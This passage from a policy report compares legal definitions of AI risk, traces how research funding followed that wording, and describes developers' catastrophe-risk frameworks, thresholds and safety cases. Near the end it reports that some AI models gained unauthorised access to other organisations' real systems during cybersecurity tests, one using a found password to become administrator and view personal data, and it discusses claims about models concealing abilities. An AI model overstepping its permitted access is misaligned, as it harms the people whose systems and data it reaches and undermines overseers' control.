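None of these definitions sets a minimum probability. Lawmakers in Colorado and California both referred to "foreseeable" risks and left companies and courts to decide how unlikely a harm must be before a developer can ignore it.

### Which events count?

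The next table applies three of the definitions to invented events. SB 53 requires developers to explain in advance how they assess and reduce such risks, and to report serious incidents. It would not itself punish most of the events in the table.

| Event | "High-risk" rules (Colorado, 2024) | "Critical harm" (SB 1047) | "Catastrophic risk" (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender's model refuses 2,000 people because of their ethnicity | Yes | No | No |
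| A frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon that kills 60 people | No | Probably | Yes |
| A frontier model attacks a power grid and causes $700 million of damage, but no injuries | No | Yes | No |
| A hospital's triage software contributes to 60 deaths over a year | Only if it discriminates unlawfully | No | No |

The lender and the frontier model's developer are also different kinds of company. A lender worth $1 billion would not train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that never sells hiring or lending software might have little to do with consequential decisions. But a company that trained a frontier model and sold a CV-screening tool based on it could fall under both sets of rules, as in the EU. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws on AI concern bias, discrimination or deception of consumers, so the RAISE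 Act is unusual.

The hospital deaths fit neither category, because the software is not a frontier model, the deaths do not come from a single incident, and the errors may affect all groups equally. Families would have to rely on malpractice and product liability law, and the Food and Drug Administration might regulate the software as a medical device. The gap in AI law matters less here because older laws already cover dangerous medical products.

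### Colorado drops "high-risk"

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its Act with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which uses neither "high-risk" nor "algorithmic discrimination". The bill covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and decisions about legal services no longer count as consequential. The word "risk" remains mainly in the documentation that developers must give their customers.

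If a lender's model contributes to a refusal, the lender must explain within 30 days what part the model played. The applicant can then ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The applicant has no right to have the score corrected. A lender that sends the notices required by federal credit law may be able to use them for this purpose.

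These rights resemble ones in the 2024 Act, but Colorado removed the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. The privacy group EPIC objected to this change, writing in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". As with the COMPAS scores, an applicant who gets a clear explanation of one refusal still cannot tell how often the model refuses people of other ethnicities.

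Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law still applies. The new Act confirms that both developers and users of a system can be liable under that law, divides liability according to fault, and voids contracts that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination to others. However, a victim generally has to discover and prove the discrimination.

It is also unclear when the state will enforce the new Act. xAI had challenged the 2024 law in court, and LawFuel reported that enforcement of both that law and its replacement was paused until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses had only an informal assurance that the attorney general would at first focus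 on "egregious and intentional violations". The Act's start date remained January 1, 2027.

California will begin applying rules on automated decisions the same day, under its privacy law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules. California's cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. If a trained loan officer analyses each score and has real authority to overrule it, California's rules don't cover the lender's model, but Colorado's still can. When California's rules apply, people can often opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human.

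California therefore addresses some of the unfair decisions that "AI risk" can refer to in a privacy law, and some of the catastrophic harms in SB 53. Someone who read only SB 53 could wrongly conclude that the state ignored unfair decisions.

### Federal policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both catastrophe and discrimination. He cited fraud, discrimination and bias in its introduction, alongside lost jobs and threats to national security. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used. The order's definition of dangerous models included those that could help non-experts make biological weapons and those that could evade human control through deception. In a separate section on civil rights, Biden directed agencies to prevent discrimination in areas such as public benefits, housing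 and criminal justice.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias". He used "bias" to mean political slant, not the unequal treatment that fairness researchers study. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan also called for testing frontier models for national security risks, so part of the concern about catastrophe remained but was now described as a security issue.

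A narrower set of federal rules, for AI that government agencies themselves use, changed less. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, had created two categories:

- "rights-impacting" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a government benefit
- "safety-impacting" AI, such as software that controls a dam or an electrical grid

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget merged its "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies still have to test these systems, assess their impact, and give people a way to appeal. The new memo omits the earlier one's specific instructions to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. In both memos, "safety" mostly meant the safety of a particular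 system in use, not the survival of humanity. Neither memo covers private lenders.

Other federal laws still forbid a private lender to discriminate. But in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, where a neutral-looking rule, such as the discount-store variable in the lender's model, disadvantages a protected group. So when a state removes its AI-specific duties and relies on older law, the protection depends heavily on who enforces that law.

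Trump also issued an order on December 11, 2025 directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to produce false results.

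Congress has considered overriding state laws too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 that would override them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

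How a law defines its subject is especially important when one government overrides another's rules. California's *SB 53* bars cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage "catastrophic risk". Because the term is narrow, cities can still regulate hiring software. A federal law that blocked dangerous models but overrode "state AI laws" in general could remove protections against unfair decisions without replacing them. Whether it did would depend on its exceptions, which can matter more to a loan applicant than the definition of an unsafe model.

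### The renamed institutes

Britain created its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The government said the institute would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the announcement, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

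The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. This is partly true, since most of the Bletchley agenda concerned misuse and loss of control, but the 2023 announcement had included bias and the 2025 one explicitly excluded it. The word "security" also suggests an attacker, such as a hacker or a terrorist, so it applies less naturally to a machine that causes a disaster while following its instructions. The institute nevertheless continued to study loss of control.

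Britain's Equality Act and data protection law still apply to a biased hiring tool after the change, and the institute has never been a regulator. But it has unusual access to the most advanced models before their release. If it doesn't test them for bias, the equality and data protection regulators may have to wait until companies have built products on the models.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems.

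"Demonstrable" is an odd criterion for the department's list. It excludes human extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in advance, but it should include discrimination, which is among the most demonstrable harms of AI. Court records in Broward County and the error rates in *Gender Shades* document that harm, yet the department did not list it. The list is easier to explain as a choice of national security over civil rights than as a choice of strong evidence over weak.

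### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

South Korea went back to a single law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI, which earlier bills called "high-risk". The category covers systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas. These include nuclear facilities, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, so the lender's credit model would probably share a category with software that helps run a nuclear plant.

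"Impact" has an advantage over "risk" here because it does not imply that anyone has calculated a probability. It also fits systems that are usually beneficial, since a loan decision always has an impact on the applicant, even when the model is right.

Like the EU, South Korea has separate duties for the most powerful models, but its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The law sets no threshold in deaths or dollars of damage. Its protections against discrimination are fairly weak. Companies that provide high-impact AI only have to "make efforts" to assess its effects on basic rights beforehand, and the maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.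 The Act excludes AI used solely for national defence or security, so autonomous weapons can fall outside it.

### China's wording

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials do not have to choose between the two as the British government did. The word can cover faulty machines, cyberattacks and threats to the state. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, age and health, and forbid content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state. The American definitions include no similar concern with harm to the government's authority.

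China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, is non-binding guidance that covers both discrimination and the possibility that AI might escape human control. China's binding rules on generative AI deal mainly with content, data and users' rights, and set no threshold for mass deaths.

Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University, suspects in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that governments define AI risk to suit themselves. Dong argues that the United States emphasises "existential risks" from "frontier models" because this makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance of AI safety. Dong concludes that defining AI risk "has itself become a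 new arena for international competition".

Dong's argument explains why governments can sign the same declaration and then regulate different things. But its descriptions of each country are too simple. By the time Dong wrote, the US government had removed "safety" from its institute's name and was asking for risks to be "demonstrable", while companies that signed Europe's code of practice had to assess loss of control but not discrimination. Colorado, California and the White House also had such different policies that it is hard to speak of one American definition.

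In September 2025, Chinese officials published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses preventing a loss of control that threatens human survival. Like the first version, it is non-binding guidance. In late 2026, Chinese developers had a legal duty to prevent their chatbots from discriminating, but still had no specific legal duty to prevent a loss of control that threatens human survival. California's SB 53, by contrast, required frontier developers to plan for catastrophe but not to check their models for bias.

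## Did the wording steer research money?

Like American lawmakers, most funders concentrated on either catastrophe or unfairness. Few used the exact term "AI risk" in programme names. They wrote instead of "robust and beneficial" AI, "safety", "alignment" or "fairness", and these labels may have affected who applied for the money and what they did with it.

### Money for preventing catastrophe

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute invited proposals for "keeping AI robust and beneficial". It chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). One project was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others were about AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of AI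 and human control of autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". In 2023, critics made a similar complaint about the institute's pause letter.

Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed $1,186,000 of the total. In March 2015 it had made "risks from artificial intelligence" a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks. It defined these as risks that could emerge "as the capabilities of AI systems increase", through deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents. That definition would hardly cover harm from a biased score that courts already use.

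Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people to work on the subject. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for one new organisation that does alignment research.

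Such totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. For 2024, one count of the funder's technical safety grants was about $28 million, the funder's own figure was "about $50 million", and the total for the broader category was $168 million.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates what other donors spend. Its figures are often best guesses. For example, it put Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, $49 million more than the funder reported. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures, the bulletin's estimates for the next two donors, and government plans for the British institute.

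| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | The funder's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million | A guess, based partly on $130 million of grants already announced |
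| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | £60 million | Planned budget for the financial year |

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it first presented mainly as a way to build national capability and spread "safe and reliable" models through the economy and public services (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*). When Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair that summer, the prime minister spoke of British "leadership in AI safety and development" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). In November the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

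The government committed the first £100 million before it made safety the main purpose. After the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its parent department, DSIT, planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030 to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project. OpenAI added $7.5 million to that fund in February 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026).

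### Money for fairness and for companies' own risks

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, started a programme with Amazon on fairness in AI. Each planned to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects. It described the subject as fairness, transparency, accountability and "potential adverse biases and effects", not as risk. It also hoped the research would lead more people to accept AI systems, which would presumably benefit Amazon. For the 2022 round, NSF announced awards of up to $9.5 million.

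Private foundations promised larger sums. In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, such as protecting democracy and workers. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition that included several of the same foundations, pledged $500 million over five years to give people more say in how AI affects work, education, culture and democracy. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Both pledges cover much more than discrimination.

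Comparing these programmes probably understates funding for fairness research, because researchers also use ordinary grants for it. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) linked 8,769 publications on reducing bias to 4,467 grants, or about one grant for every two publications. That ratio has fallen since its peak. The study counted grants, not dollars, so it cannot show whether fairness research received less money than research on catastrophic risks.

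There is no sound estimate of total spending on "AI risk" in the corporate sense. Companies seldom report what they spend on AI governance, and much of the cost is probably the time of lawyers, validators and auditors who also do other work. The hypothetical lender would spend $400,000 to replace a variable and retest its credit model, but its accounts might record this as ordinary software maintenance, and a forecast of AI governance software sales would not include it.

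### The relabelling prediction

When Lee Sharkey proposed the term "AI accidents" in 2017, one reader worried that computer science departments might relabel ordinary research as "AI safety" if money became available, especially from governments. The reader recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology in the 2000s. The reader suggested the name "Artificial Intelligence Motivation" instead, because most AI doesn't seem to have motives and the name would be harder to apply to ordinary research.

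Sharkey replied that he doubted AI safety would ever attract enough money for this to matter much. He was more worried that research on very advanced AI would get too little money, since many people disliked the subject. If that research shared a name with work on ordinary accidents, it might receive some of the money meant for that work.

Open Philanthropy was probably already worried about relabelling by then. When it reviewed the Future of Life Institute's grants a year and a half after the projects began, which would have been in early 2017, it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety while the researchers continued work they would have done anyway. It did not say how many proposals were like this.

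The terms of the competition may have encouraged the practice. Some applicants were unsure what research was eligible. Many of the grants lasted three years and averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. A professor could hardly start a new line of research with that, but could easily add a paragraph about safety when describing existing work.

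Some grantees did describe new work. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said his grant would launch research on how an AI system can behave cautiously in situations its designers never anticipated. However, he said this in the press release announcing the grants, where grantees were unlikely to admit to relabelling existing work.

In 2023 NSF and Open Philanthropy combined their aims under one label when they invited proposals for "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems". Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF wrote that safe systems had to be "robust to extreme events" and that people had to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. An engineer working on self-driving cars could apply without considering extinction. NSF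 later announced $10.9 million in awards.

Sharkey and the reader who disagreed with him could both find support in this programme. Taxpayers helped to pay for research that a donor hoped would prevent a catastrophe, but the donor also contributed, and the research may have been ordinary engineering.

Grant titles are poor evidence of relabelling because the funder may dictate their wording. In its programme with Amazon, for example, NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "FAI:", for "Fairness in Artificial Intelligence", so that label does not show how researchers saw their own work.

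The tests that researchers use are more informative. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on AI safety benchmarks across dozens of models. On many benchmarks, models that were more capable in general or trained with more computing power scored higher. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety. This is evidence that the "safety" label covers ordinary work, but not that grants were the reason, since companies also have commercial reasons to call their models safe.

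The meaning of "safety" may also have widened for reasons unrelated to money. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where the word usually refers to harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that people have extended it to other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms to mental wellbeing. They think this happened partly because AI can do kinds of harm that older machines could not. This is compatible with the relabelling prediction, because a computer scientist might sincerely come to see reliability work as safety research and also know that a grant was available for it.

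### Does money lead research or follow it?

In 2026 a LessWrong user published a dataset on the "genealogy" of AI safety. It covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Each entry lists the year, the people or organisation involved, the research direction, any sum of money, a source and a level of confidence. The dataset includes 79 grants and government programmes worth $763.6 million. The compiler measured research by searching the titles and abstracts of preprints for keywords.

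Grants came before most of the research in some fields and after it began in others. Recorded grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications on the subject. In interpretability, the study of how models work internally, the number of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for it. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities appeared in 2022 and 2023, but recorded grants for such tests began in 2024 and soon totalled about $97 million.

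The figure for interpretability is almost certainly too low because it leaves out researchers' salaries at companies such as Anthropic, a $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire, and any grants recorded under broader headings. If company budgets paid for much of the work, the money may not have followed the research at all.

The compiler also concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion depends partly on counting the £100 million for the British taskforce, which the government had first announced mainly for capability and adoption. By 2026 it was out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than ten times the British institute's annual budget.

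A more basic limitation of the dataset as a test of the relabelling prediction is that it cannot separate relabelled work from new research. The number of papers that matched its safety keywords rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, but this could reflect either new research or researchers adding "AI safety" to the abstracts of papers they were going to write anyway. A better test would compare how grant winners' research changed after their awards with how unsuccessful applicants' research changed over the same years.

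### Donors' beliefs, public attention and wording

Donors' beliefs explain the early money for preventing catastrophe better than public attention does. Musk and Open Philanthropy started giving in 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared. According to the genealogy dataset, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. The growth was uneven. In 2017, a single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the $43.2 million it spent.

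Individual advisers also influenced which proposals were funded. Dario Amodei, who was on the review panel for the 2015 grants, argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won funding. Open Philanthropy had the impression that the ten would not have advanced without his support. All the applicants had answered the same call, so its wording cannot explain why some proposals advanced and others did not.

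The two NSF programmes also suggest that the choice of partner mattered. NSF funded fairness research with Amazon and safety research with Open Philanthropy, each with a budget of about $20 million. Open Philanthropy was already looking for ways to prevent catastrophe and would have had little reason to pay for the fairness programme, whatever NSF called it.

Coefficient Giving's recent growth supports the same conclusion. The organization attributes the increase mainly to a belief that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and to its preparations for a possible wave of new donors. It now makes many of these grants through a fund called Navigating Transformative AI, whose name omits the word "risk", but its call for governance proposals still lists the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among its concerns.

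Public attention probably mattered more to governments and to the foundations that wanted to protect democracy and workers. The British government announced its £100 million five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the first foundation pledge followed about six months later. But attention alone cannot explain why some of the new money went to preventing catastrophe and some to other public concerns.

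Wording seems to have affected who could use the money more than how much there was. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that past AI safety grants, including OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British Alignment Project, went mainly to technical alignment work. A paper based only on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A psychologist studying why people trust chatbots too much might therefore find that a call for "alignment" proposals suited neither the subject nor the budget.

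Wording also spread from one funder to another. An NSF programme director contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over government calls than it had expected.

Certain words may also have cost researchers money. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many NSF grants, including some related to diversity. Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in the New York Times that Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, had lost a grant for teaching people about AI. Fiesler received no official explanation but suspected the word "misinformation" in the grant's abstract was the reason. Another cancelled project was about using AI to reduce bias in medical information, according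 to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reported that the administration ended or froze more than 3,800 grants across the NSF and the National Institutes of Health that year, with about $3 billion unspent. Most of these grants were unrelated to AI.

Officials objected to whole subjects as well as to words, so a new title would not have saved every project. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes GenderMag, a project on making software work equally well for people of different genders. GenderMag lost two NSF grants, one just weeks after the agency had approved the project's latest annual report. NSF had also removed diversity from its priorities, so the project had little prospect of replacing the money. Some researchers changed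 direction to keep supporting their students. Others might have been able to continue the same work under a different description. Sharkey's reader predicted this kind of relabelling, but as a way to win money rather than to keep it.

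## How did AI developers apply risk management to catastrophe?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written policies for preventing catastrophe that look much like a bank's policy on model risk. The companies list the dangers, test each model for them, and decide in advance which results call for stronger safeguards. They are applying the methods used for "AI risk" in the corporate sense to "AI risk" in the catastrophic sense. In 2002, Bostrom dismissed ordinary risk management as ineffective against existential risks, but two decades later other researchers urged AI developers to start with it.

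### Techniques from other industries

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for techniques that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They kept techniques that could deal with harm to society, not only to a business, and with very unlikely but very severe events. They dropped those designed for faulty hardware or for people doing routine tasks. The table applies the ten they selected to the danger that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon.

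| Technique | Purpose | How it works | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Find risks | Imagine possible futures and look for the risks in each | If models could plan laboratory work, who might misuse them? |
| Fishbone method | Find risks | Start from a disaster and keep asking how it might occur | How could an attacker have got the instructions? |
| Risk taxonomy | Find risks | Sort risks into categories and look for gaps | Has the company considered toxins as well as viruses? |
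| Causal mapping | Analyse risks | Draw causes and consequences and how they interact | Would cheaper laboratory equipment make a model's help more dangerous? |
| Delphi technique | Analyse risks | Collect and combine experts' forecasts | How likely is an attack within five years? |
| Cross-impact analysis | Analyse risks | Ask experts how one event affects the chance of another | How much would a stolen model raise the chance of an attack? |
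| Bow tie analysis | Analyse risks | Draw an event's causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and controls on both | What would stop the attacker, and what would limit the deaths? |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Analyse risks | Look for unsafe states in a whole system and ask how its controls could fail | Could staff leave a filter switched off? |
| Checklist | Judge risks | Answer standard questions before routine decisions | Has anyone tested this version for help with weapons? |
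| Risk matrix | Judge risks | Compare risks by likelihood and severity | Is the danger great enough to delay the release? |

Koessler and Schuett recommended taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices most strongly. They expected risk managers in other industries to find many of the techniques obvious. They also warned that these techniques "will not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, and that developers would also have to test their models for dangerous abilities. In a survey they cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training one. Assessing risks before training is harder because there is no model to test yet.

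Schuett also proposed that AI developers adopt the three lines of defence common in banks. The researchers who build a model would be the first line, a separate risk team the second, and internal auditors who report to the board the third. Auditors could more easily check whether staff had run the tests the company promised than whether those tests measured the right thing.

### The companies' frameworks

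Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The current version (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". It identifies abilities and uses that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each would require.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to such harm easier, and the framework requires safeguards before its release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and the framework requires safeguards during its development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm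 without precautions. Its September 2025 version covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is much narrower than the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could count under SB 53 but would fall far short of the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition. Koessler and Schuett used a higher threshold still, something like several million deaths. Because these definitions differ, a developer may need one plan for the law and another for its own policy. Anthropic has both, and its *Voluntary commitments* explains that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers the company's duties under SB 53.

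All three companies use a model's abilities as the main trigger for safeguards. Under a risk matrix, safeguards would also depend on how likely anyone is to use those abilities to cause harm.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Critics later cited this decision when they called the company unsafe. The policy now relies on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviewers, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

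The usual argument for this change is that if one company stops alone, less careful rivals will take the lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds much the same position in Anthropic's share prospectus. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but thinks other measures to slow development must apply to the whole industry.

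Banks have less of this problem because supervisors apply similar rules to their competitors. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed comparable rules for AI, under which developers of the most capable models would test them for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency that could act on them.

Anthropic can still choose to stop. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model. The original promise was voluntary too, so nobody could have enforced it in court. But outsiders knew from it what to expect, and could have criticised the company for breaking it.

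### One threshold, from test to decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026), a document about the model's abilities and dangers, describes the two thresholds the company uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

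No company can test for CB-2 directly, because that would mean developing a new weapon. Anthropic relies on substitute tests, some automated and some run by people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence from these tests. The most recent automated test MCNAIR knew of, from May 2026, involved designing sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. MCNAIR also highlighted how much Anthropic depends on labor-intensive tests. These may be hard to repeat thoroughly for every model, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

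The results have also become harder to interpret. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold in mid-2026, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold with "some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

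Although the model had not crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic did not give everyone full access to it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. So Anthropic's decision depended on who would use the model as well as on its test results, and CB-2 is not a line between safe and dangerous models.

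These safeguards can also block people who mean no harm. Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A student with an innocent question could therefore get no answer, much as a cautious lender turns down people who would have repaid. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such mistakes. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology, which could help either medicine or an attacker.

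Safeguards can also fail because they are switched off. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An analyst using STPA would look for this kind of failure, which a test of what the model knows about biology could not reveal.

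### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write them for regulators. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before its release.

Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already followed a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe misalignment running through a whole model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This format lets critics say which claim they reject and why. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A bank supervisor would be unlikely to accept a model's review of its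 own safety as independent, but Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers.

In the September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company later told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during such tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, and then saw someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The change in wording alone does not show how much more probable the company now thought a catastrophe was.

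Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. A risk model maps the possible paths from a hazard to harm, then estimates how likely each path is and how much damage it would do. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and its writers need not look for every path. Anthropic's seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is meant to address this. If the company has overlooked an important path, its evidence about the others does not show that the system is safe.

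### What fails to carry over

Even with good tests, an AI developer can't check its forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics against a record of past ones, the way a bank checks its forecasts against past loans. Touzet and colleagues also warn that published estimates often neglect how events depend on one another.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that an attacker has to design a biological weapon, obtain the materials, produce it and release it. If each step has a 10% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is:

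0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

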